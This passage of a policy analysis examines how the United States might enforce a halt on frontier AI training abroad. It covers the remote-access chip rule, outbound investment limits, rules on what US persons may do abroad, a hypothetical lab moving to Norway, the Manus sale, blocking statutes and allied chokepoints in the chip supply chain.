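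The bill is less specific about action abroad. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says US policy would be to pursue international agreements, work with allies and use measures "such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere. It mentions no automatic chip ban and no standard for foreign countries to meet. The president could negotiate over the controls or leave them as they are.

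Neither bill is close to becoming law. The superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats have since won the midterm elections, and some want to make a pause a top priority. But both bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Trump could veto new versions.

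### Keeping a lead or sharing a halt

Current controls are meant to keep the United States ahead. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill described by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), would require the Commerce Department to certify that chip sales to adversaries do not harm America's technological advantage. According to the Cairo Review essay, early proposals to limit computing power aimed to prevent anyone from misusing AI, but by 2022 the main aim was to slow China.

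A government enforcing a halt would need the same chip export controls, but to make foreign labs stop when its own do. Chinese officials could judge whether the purpose had changed by watching what happens in the United States. If American companies kept adding chips during the halt, they would be preparing to pull further ahead when it ended. If the ban covered only China, or set no condition for lifting it that China could meet, it would look like a continuation of the old policy.

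Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill is better on this point than its odd list of conditions suggests, because it would stop new data centres in the United States and apply the same export test to allies. But freezing both countries' chips at today's numbers would leave American labs with about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, so Beijing would have reason to ask for something in return.

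More chips are the obvious offer to China, but H200s may not be enough while Beijing itself is restricting imports of them. Blackwell chips would be more tempting, but they would also let Chinese labs train the next generation of models if the agreement broke down.

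## Rented computing abroad and the US remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese lab that cannot import Nvidia's best chips may still be able to use them abroad. It can rent servers in Malaysia, send its training data there and download the finished model. US chip controls did little to prevent this until November 2026, when BIS issued a rule on remote access. A government that halted frontier training at home would need a similar rule, or foreign labs could keep training frontier models on rented American chips.

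### How the gap arose

In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS did not say whether this covered a Malaysian company that kept the chips in its own building and rented them to Chinese customers. It had been telling cloud providers since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so the providers had good reason to think such rentals were legal.

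Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). NDTV Profit cites a JPMorgan report that the share of Nvidia's revenue from customers with Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls began. But a billing address does not show where a chip ended up, and smugglers probably took some of these chips on to China.

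### Chinese labs in foreign data centres

In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a data centre there. Later that year the *Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta through an Indonesian telecoms firm. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia.

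No court has tested these accounts, but they fit the Institute for Progress's estimate that Chinese labs rent nearly a quarter of their computing power abroad.

The claims about Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, are weaker. NDTV Profit says the US government alleged that Moonshot was using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and that the company had reportedly also sought access to chips in Europe. The article doesn't name the data centres or say how many chips were involved. Even if both claims are true, Moonshot may not have broken any rules as companies then understood them.

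The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is better documented. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singapore police inspected its sites, and the US Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

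US officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China but have not proved it. In November 2026 the two departments still referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Singapore confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped to Malaysia, and Malaysia said it was checking whether chips had since left the country. Sending chips to China would have broken the older export controls, but if Megaspeed only rented them out in Malaysia, its business was the kind the new rule is meant to restrict.

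The case also added to the political pressure for a rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and BIS released the rule four days later.

### What the rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it. Its main provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies from certain countries. A supplier counts as knowing this if it is aware that it is very likely.

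The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", or total processing performance. A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each step. National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the limit, as would 334 of its newer B200s. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta total almost seven times the limit. BIS counts the combined computing power available to all of a data centre's covered customers, so ten small Chinese firms renting 80 H100s each would also put the data centre over the limit.

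The covered customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes. These countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba is covered because Alibaba is headquartered in China.

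The rule does not define remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The term usually means using chips in someone else's data centre without receiving the hardware, software or technology. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a covered company, which includes access through a middleman, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is needed when another customer uses the computers to train models for a covered company. A Chinese lab therefore could not avoid the rule by hiring a Singaporean contractor to do the training.

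Chip sellers and data centres share the job of identifying these customers. BIS expects a data centre to check who its customers are and who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The chip seller must obtain records of those checks and be able to give them to BIS. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping.

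If a data centre receives chips and later starts renting them to covered companies above the limit, it needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster.

The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed, if the supplier reports the arrangement. It also does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported.

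The rule separately requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. American-owned buyers are exempt only if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight notes that chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with an exception for preapproved companies.

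### Doubts about the drafting and the legal basis

The main legal doubt is whether BIS has the power to regulate a service. The Export Control Reform Act lets it control exports and transfers of items, but a Malaysian company that rents out computing power sends its customer no chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, and then issued the rule without the Act.

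BIS can answer that it is controlling the chips and only setting conditions on their use. US export rules have long barred shipments for certain uses, such as making missiles. This argument is strong for new shipments. For chips already in Malaysia, BIS relies on its definition of a transfer, which includes a change of use within a foreign country. An operator that stops serving Malaysian banks with its chips and rents them to Alibaba instead fits that definition. But an operator that has rented its chips to Alibaba since they arrived has not changed their use, and WilmerHale finds that the rule does not identify which prohibition its 90-day licence would lift.

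BIS also says its 2023 rule already covered some rentals. It considers a data centre's chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company uses more than half of the computing power, and it says companies that broke the rule should report themselves. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects contestable. If BIS is right, some data centres in Southeast Asia had relied on illegal rentals for up to three years without a clear warning.

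BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale sees the announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government. Such disagreement could affect enforcement, because BIS has to issue licences and investigate violations under a rule that other departments wanted.

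Companies may still find the rule hard to challenge in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts actions under it from most of the usual judicial review.

### Two bills and Nvidia's own limit

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument about BIS's authority by letting the Commerce Department control remote use of chips much as it controls physical exports. The bill defines remote access as using a controlled item through a network from a different location. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by mid-November, according to Mint. The bill will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027.

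Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, covers data centres in the United States, which the November rule leaves out. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced it in June 2026, before it had a title. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) says American cloud companies would have to find out whether certain foreign customers were using their data centres to train AI models. Reporting suspicious customers seems to be voluntary, since Gottheimer said the bill would give companies the "legal clarity" to do so. If so, a cloud company might identify a dangerous training run and not report it, in order to keep a profitable customer.

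In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that came closer to what a halt would need. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The administration left office without finalizing the rule.

Nvidia told customers in 2026 that it would not sell chips to buyers that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed by Mint. It also warned that the Remote Access Security Act could expose both Nvidia and its customers to legal action.

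Nvidia's limit matches BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, but it is a poor way to stop a large training run. A cloud company with 100,000 Blackwell chips could rent 49,000 of them to one Chinese lab and still meet Nvidia's limit. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in about eight months. That contract would far exceed BIS's new limit and would need a licence.

### Could the rule stop one training run?

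Suppose the United States halts training runs above 10²⁷ operations at home, and a Chinese lab plans such a run on 100,000 rented Blackwell chips in Johor, Malaysia. The run would take 116 days and far exceed BIS's limit. With 333 of these chips, just under the limit, it would take about 95 years.

BIS's best chance of stopping the run would come before the chips arrived, when it could refuse the seller a licence. It reviews applications case by case, and could refuse one because of the data centre's location and customers, even if it knew nothing about the planned run.

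Once the chips are in Johor, BIS has less control. A data centre that begins renting to the lab without a licence is breaking the rule, but BIS cannot switch off its servers. If the lab was already a tenant when the rule took effect, it could complete more than three quarters of the run during the 90 days the data centre has to obtain a licence. If the data centre misses that deadline, the threatened penalty is a restriction on future exports, which might come after the run had finished.

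The rule would not apply to a French or American developer doing the same training run in Johor, because neither is a covered customer. BIS could refuse to license new chips for a Malaysian-owned data centre whoever its customers were, but American-owned data centres do not need that licence. To halt training everywhere, BIS would have to extend section 744.24 to customers from all countries, including allies.

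A 200-megawatt site would be hard to hide, and BIS could learn about it from sellers' records. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will also have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

None of this would show whether the chips were training a new model or answering questions with an old one. The operator could make a good guess, because a training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls during the day. But the rule mostly requires operators to identify their customers, and it does not require them to report training runs. The exemption for recommendation systems also gives a lab a reason to lie about what it is doing.

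**Customer identity.** A lab could set up a company in Singapore to rent the chips. If the lab owned the company, the test of where its ultimate parent is headquartered would apply. If a friendly investor owned it, the data centre would have to discover that the work was for the lab, perhaps by checking who paid and who received the model.

BIS's presumption against data centres that refuse to answer does not help if a front company answers with false documents. Paper checks can miss such documents, as the approval of New Matrix, whose building was empty, suggests.

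BIS had already tried similar checks in January 2026, when it eased its policy on selling H200s to China. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* requires the buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The limit applies to one data centre or to "linked data centers", which share work and data as a single system, including over digital connections. A cloud company therefore could not avoid the limit by dividing the 100,000 chips among several of its own connected buildings. The lab could rent from unrelated providers and stay below the limit at each, but it would need about 300 providers to get that many chips.

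Ordinary training would run poorly across so many distant sites, but reinforcement learning is easier to divide. Each site can run copies of the model on problems and send back only the attempts and their scores. A lab with a modest cluster in China could rent 700 H100s from each of ten foreign providers to add 7,000 chips for this work. BIS might argue that the lab's software had linked the sites, but each provider would see only its own small rental.

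The same rule covers chips from Nvidia's main US competitors, such as AMD. It also covers many foreign chips, because of the foreign direct product rule. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export controls.

That warning may deter a data-centre operator that also wants to buy from Nvidia. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Ascend processors, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. But a Chinese lab with enough Ascend chips would have little reason to send them to Malaysia, since it could train at home. The remote-access rule would then only move the run to China, where the lab might have to wait longer for chips.

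**The host state's consent.** American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police and would need similar help in Johor. Malaysia has offered some help. Its trade ministry said it would not let the country be used to get around export controls, according to The Korea Times.

However, the ministry was talking about chips leaving Malaysia, and a Chinese lab that trains in Johor uses chips that stay there. Malaysia earns money from data centres and trades heavily with China, so it might not want to expel a customer whose work was legal under Malaysian law.

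The United States could put pressure on the Malaysian government as well as the operator. BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. These threats would matter to a country that wanted more American chips, but they might take months to work. If Malaysia agreed that the run was dangerous, it could order the data centre to cut the power the same day. To get that agreement quickly, the US government would probably have to show Malaysian officials the test results that led to its own halt.

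## Investment limits and rules on what US persons may do abroad

A government can also regulate what its own citizens, companies and investors do abroad. The United States already limits American investment in foreign technology companies and restricts what Americans may do for foreign weapons programmes. Officials wrote these rules with China and other rivals in mind, so the rules would do little to stop an American lab from moving to a friendly country during a halt.

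### Which AI investments the Treasury bans

Since 2 January 2025, the Treasury Department's Outbound Investment Security Program has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. The department does not approve deals in advance. Investors must decide for themselves whether a deal is banned, needs only a report within 30 days of completion, or falls outside the rules, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule To Implement The COINS Act* (2026).

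For AI, the answer depends on the purpose of the Chinese company's system and the computing used to train it. Pillsbury's *Prohibited and notifiable transactions* sets out the banned category, which the table compares with the one that investors only have to report:

| Test | Banned | Reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Designed only for, or intended for, military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Designed partly for those uses, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots |
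| Training | More than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the data is mainly biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations |

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If V3 was the company's largest model and had no military or surveillance purpose, an American fund could have bought a stake in DeepSeek in early 2025 as long as it reported the purchase.

The rules also have large exceptions. Americans can buy shares in listed Chinese AI companies, and they can put up to $2 million into a foreign fund that backs private ones. Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) explains that the programme is aimed at the help that comes with American money, such as management advice and contacts. Small shareholders provide little of this help.

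The rules apply to US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. Under the Treasury Department's final rule (2024), an American parent company must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent a foreign subsidiary from making a banned investment, and must report any investment by the subsidiary that is subject to notification.

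A parent usually has more than half of the votes in a company or on its board, and control passes down a chain of subsidiaries. Suppose a San Francisco lab has 60% of the votes in an Irish company, which has 60% of the votes in a Singaporean one. The Treasury attributes the Irish company's full 60% to the lab, so the lab is responsible for the Singaporean company too. If the lab had only 40% of the votes in the Irish company, the Treasury would multiply the two shares to get 24%, and the lab would not be responsible for the Singaporean company.

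In July 2026 the department fined an American company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). Dechert calls this the programme's first enforcement action.

The rules also apply to Americans who make decisions at foreign companies. An American partner at an Abu Dhabi fund may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American fund, even if all the money is Emirati.

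### What the COINS Act would change

The investment programme began under an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. In December 2025 Congress wrote it into statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the defence law for 2026. The Act's provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). The Act also adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries covered, though the Treasury now leaves Venezuela out because Maduro has lost power.

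The Treasury proposed new rules under the Act on 22 October 2026 and set a comment deadline of 7 December. Final rules are due by 13 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026), and the 2025 rules apply until the new ones take effect.

The proposal would drop the computing thresholds and the reportable category for AI. Americans could no longer make a covered investment in any company from the listed countries that develops an AI system, however weak. Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026) says this would include companies that only extend another company's model, for example with software that lets the model carry out tasks by itself. Americans could keep their existing stakes but could add to them only if they had made a binding commitment before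 the rules took effect.

Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury as saying that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". This complicates any proposal to halt training above a fixed number of operations. But the Treasury can accept a crude rule because the United States loses little when an American fund cannot invest in a harmless Chinese robot maker. A domestic halt that covered every AI system would shut down much of the software industry, so Congress would still need a threshold, however imperfect.

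### Export rules on what Americans may do

Section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations controls the activities of US persons, whereas most export rules control goods, software and technology. Without a licence, US persons may not support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missile programmes, or military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Support includes taking a job or performing a service that a person knows may assist one of these uses, even if nothing involved comes from the United States.

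In October 2022 BIS used this section against China's chip industry. A rule it published on 7 October required US persons to get a licence to deliver or service equipment for Chinese factories that made advanced chips, including memory chips with 128 or more layers. This part of the rule took effect on 12 October.

Companies reacted before they were sure what the rule meant. The American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American employees to stop serving all customers in China. The Chinese toolmaker Naura took its American engineers off development work, and YMTC asked American staff in important technical jobs to leave. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

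BIS said at the end of the month that the rule did not cover clerical work. A year later it exempted Americans working for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries, so an American at ASML no longer needed a personal licence. Both suggest that the original rule had stopped more work than BIS intended.

In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on how the same section applies to AI. Americans may need a licence to help train a model for a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo if they know the model will serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. For example, an American consultant would need a licence to help a Beijing company train a missile-design model in Malaysia, but generally not to help it train a customer-service chatbot. The guidance does not cover ordinary frontier training, even of a model that could later help someone build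 a weapon.

### An American lab that moves to Norway

Suppose the United States halts frontier model training, but only within its borders. A San Francisco lab sets up a Norwegian subsidiary and gives it $2 billion. The lab sends over 40 engineers, of whom 26 are US citizens or permanent residents and 14 are foreigners on work visas. The subsidiary rents 100,000 chips near Narvik, copies the weights of the lab's unfinished model there and hires 60 local engineers.

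| What the lab moves | Closest existing rule | Would the rule stop it? | What a new law could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Outbound investment rule | No | Ban funding for halted training in any country |
| American engineers | Section 744.6 | No, unless the work supports weapons or military intelligence | Ban US persons from halted training anywhere |
| Model weights | A BIS letter requiring an export licence | Probably, if it arrives before the transfer | Require a licence for all weights above a set level |
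| Rented computing | BIS remote-access rule | No | Cover American-owned customers |
| Foreign hires | None | No | Make the parent stop its subsidiary |

The outbound investment rule does not apply because Norway is not on its list of countries. The Treasury could not easily extend it, since the COINS Act names the countries, and the Treasury's power to cover more technologies is tied to those countries' military and intelligence capabilities. If the lab went to Shanghai instead, the rule would cover its new subsidiary. The rule already bans American companies from setting up a subsidiary in China to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations.

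The president could try emergency economic powers instead. These require a foreign threat, but here the danger comes from an American company's model. The government could argue that the threat became foreign when the work moved to Narvik, but a court might not accept that a transfer to an ally is a national emergency.

The 26 engineers who are citizens or permanent residents remain US persons in Norway, but section 744.6 does not restrict commercial training. Congress could add that restriction. Even then, the 14 engineers on visas would stop being US persons when they left the United States, unless they had another status that made them US persons.

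BIS has a better chance of stopping the lab from sending its model weights abroad. Sending them to Norway is an ordinary export, so BIS would not need the contested theory it used in June 2026, when it treated access to a chatbot as an export. It could send the lab a similar letter, though it would have to explain why a Norwegian data centre posed an unacceptable risk.

No current rule requires the lab to get a licence to send the weights to Narvik. The now-rescinded AI diffusion rule covered closed weights from models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*). Even that rule had an exception for American companies in most countries, so the lab might have been able to send the weights without a licence.

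If the letter arrives after the weights have reached Norway, BIS can still restrict their transfer to someone else. But training the model further on the same computers is not an export, so the subsidiary could probably continue.

An American-owned company in Norway is not a covered customer under the rule on remote access to computing. US law also does not stop local engineers from working on the model if they receive nothing that needs an export licence.

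Congress could close most of these gaps by making the parent responsible for whatever its subsidiary does. It did this with Iran in 2012, exposing American companies to penalties if foreign companies they owned or controlled did business there. A halt written the same way would force the lab to end the run or face penalties in the United States, where it has most of its staff and property.

The host country might resist a US order. In 1965 the US Treasury told Fruehauf, an American company, to make its French subsidiary cancel a contract for truck trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and a judge appointed an administrator who ran the company for three months so that it could deliver the trailers. The US government accepted that Fruehauf had lost control and took no further action. A Norwegian court could do something similar if a US order threatened a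 large local employer.

The lab could also sell the subsidiary to foreign investors. The parent would then no longer control the subsidiary, and the law would have to rely on its rules for individual Americans and for model weights.

### Whether others replace the money and the people

The Treasury acknowledged in 2024 that investors from other countries, including some that are not US allies, might replace Americans in banned deals. It said it could not estimate how often this would happen.

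From 2021 to 2023, 180 American investors made about 318 deals in Chinese semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, or 106 a year, and the Treasury thought the true number was higher. According to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the Treasury had received roughly 100 notifications in the 21 months to October 2026. That is about 57 a year, but the drop does not show that the rule deterred investors, because the earlier figure includes deals that are now banned and others that never needed a report. American venture capital had also been leaving China for other reasons.

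Some of the replacement money is easy to identify. In 2024 Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The American firm Sequoia Capital separated from its Chinese arm, which became HongShan and kept investing in Chinese AI. In January 2026 Z.ai and its rival MiniMax each raised more than $500 million by listing shares in Hong Kong. Americans can now buy those shares legally because of the exception for listed companies.

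Chinese labs may still have lost something in these cases, because a company that raises the same amount from a Saudi fund may miss an American investor's contacts and advice. But a lack of money does not seem to be holding back the strongest Chinese labs. DeepSeek's founder said his problem was chips, and a Chinese hedge fund pays for his research.

The limits on American staff seem to have had more effect at first, but companies adapted. ASML could send Dutch engineers instead of Americans, and China accounted for more than a quarter of its machine sales in 2023. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen in 2022. He stayed at the company, and by 2025 its filings listed him as a Chinese national. AMEC's revenue nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, partly because Chinese factories needed substitutes for American tools.

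YMTC fared worse, cutting staff and delaying a new factory after the United States restricted its access to equipment as well as to American workers. Yet by early 2025 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, had found YMTC memory with about 270 active layers, more than twice the number at which the 2022 rule applied to a factory. The withdrawal of American workers may have delayed this chip, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the equipment controls.

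AI researchers could be harder to replace than service engineers, since few people have worked on the largest training runs. They can also move more easily because they do not need a factory full of familiar machines. A rule on US persons would force each American to give up the work or risk prosecution. Giving up citizenship would remove that risk for future work, but a researcher with valuable company shares might then owe US tax on unrealised gains.

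### How China stopped Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and data analysis. Its founders started the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, after the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more.

The Chinese government did not accept that Manus had become a foreign company. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with China's rules on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. In March the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the sale and told the parties to undo it.

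Meta had already begun using Manus in its own products by then, and some Manus staff had joined Meta's Singapore office. Chinese officials could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned, but their power over founders who were in China gave Meta and Manus a strong reason to cooperate, even though both companies were outside China.

A US government trying to bring a lab back from Norway would have a similar advantage if the founders had homes, families or shares in California. Without a criminal case, it would find it harder to stop them from leaving the United States. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed the government to revoke a citizen's passport on national security grounds, but he was already living abroad, and the decision did not stop him from working there.

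Manus also shows how much the proposed American investment rules would change. The Treasury reportedly asked Benchmark about its investment in Manus, whose agent ran largely on other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Under the 2025 rules, that was a reason to think Manus did not develop AI. The October proposal would count building an agent on Claude as development, and the investment would be illegal if the Treasury considered Manus Chinese.

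### Laws that forbid compliance

Some governments have made it illegal for companies on their territory to obey certain foreign laws. The EU's blocking statute, adopted in 1996, prohibits European companies from complying with listed US sanctions laws, mainly those on Cuba and Iran. It also binds subsidiaries of American companies if they are incorporated in the EU.

The list contains no law on AI. If Congress ordered American parent companies to stop training at their foreign subsidiaries, the European Commission could propose adding that law to the list, and the European Parliament and the member states would have two months to object. Once the law was listed, an Irish subsidiary would face penalties in Ireland for obeying it and might expose its parent to penalties in the United States for refusing.

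Companies have usually feared the United States more. When Washington restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to its list within months, but the French oil company Total still abandoned a large Iranian gas project. American banks took part in more than 90% of Total's financing. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the statute in *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), a case about a German telephone company that had cancelled an Iranian bank's contracts. The court ruled that if the evidence suggests a company ended a contract to comply with US sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason. But it allowed an exception where the cost of keeping the contract would be disproportionate.

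China adopted its own blocking rules in January 2021. The commerce ministry can forbid compliance with a foreign measure that unjustifiably stops Chinese companies from doing normal business with third countries, and a company that loses money because others complied can sue them. A US rule that prevents Alibaba from renting chips in Malaysia fits this description fairly well, but an order that stops an American lab from selling to customers in Shanghai does not, because no third country is involved.

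A broader Chinese law from June 2021 prohibits organisations from applying discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies. Beijing could try to use it against a US halt that singled out China, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they have little to lose. A chip supplier or cloud company with Chinese customers would have much more to lose.

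## Joint action by the countries that make AI chips possible

Nvidia depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany to make its chips. If those countries joined an American halt, they could limit the supply of new AI chips everywhere, including to labs outside American jurisdiction.

### Where the supply chain is narrowest

TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips. It prints their finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and it buys their mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. One machine fills containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an essay in Mint, so it would be very hard to smuggle.

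Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for EUV lithography, and Japanese firms make most of the chemicals. TSMC then packages each AI chip with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a similar scale.

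Nobody has deliberately stopped any of these steps worldwide, so the times below are rough estimates based on normal production:

| What stops | Main suppliers | When the output of AI chips would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | TSMC | Within days |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Within weeks, as stocks run out |
| Maintenance of EUV machines | ASML | Within weeks or months, as parts wear out |
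| Light-sensitive chemicals | Japanese firms | Within months, because they do not keep long |
| Starting new wafers | TSMC | After about three months, when wafers already in the factory are finished |
| New EUV machines | ASML | No fall at first, but growth would slow after a year or more |
| Mirrors for new machines | Zeiss | Later still, once ASML had used its stock |

ASML and Zeiss are the clearest monopolies, but withholding new machines would have little effect during a short halt. Taiwan could have an effect much sooner, and so could ASML if it stopped maintaining machines it had already sold.

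### How the allies restricted chipmaking equipment for China

The controls on equipment for Chinese factories are the best test so far of whether these countries can act together. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 by withholding an export licence. Chinese factories could still buy ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns. They can use the better DUV machines to make fairly advanced chips, including Huawei's AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times.

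The United States restricted its own equipment in October 2022, before it had persuaded its allies to do the same. On 27 January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an agreement, which they did not publish. Each government then wrote its own rules:

| In force | Government | What the rule covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Equipment and American workers' services for advanced Chinese factories |
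| 23 July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment, with easier terms for 42 countries, not including China |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's newer immersion DUV machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards |
| November 2023 | United States | Two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, for advanced factories |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | The same two models, so that ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington |
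| April 2025 | Netherlands | More measuring and inspection equipment |

The Japanese rule took effect six months after the agreement and the Dutch rule after seven. ASML already had licences to ship some of the restricted machines until the end of 2023. Its sales to China rose sharply in the meantime:

| Quarter of 2023 | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 8% | €0.4 billion |
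| April–June | 24% | €1.3 billion |
| July–September | 46% | €2.4 billion |
| October–December | 39% | €2.2 billion |

Over the whole year, ASML sold China nearly three times as much machinery as in 2022. ASML said that many of the machines were for less advanced chips, and that it could fill old Chinese orders because other customers had delayed theirs. Some of the increase would therefore have happened without the controls. But Chinese companies had a strong reason to buy early, and they bought some equipment that the agreement was meant to keep from them.

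A coordinated halt negotiated at the same speed would be too slow. Chinese labs are about seven months behind American ones, so they could catch up before the allies' rules took effect.

The allies also refused some American requests. ASML's machines need regular repairs, spare parts and software updates, and in 2024 the Biden administration pressed the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing those in China. Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, said his government would take ASML's economic interests into account. The government continued to license servicing rather than ban it outright.

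Neither the Netherlands nor Japan copied the American rule limiting what citizens may do for Chinese factories. Washington later narrowed the difference by exempting Americans who work at companies from friendly countries.

The allies were cautious partly because they feared retaliation. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rule, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Toyota had privately warned Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals needed for cars if Japan tightened its controls again.

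### American pressure and the Pax Silica declaration

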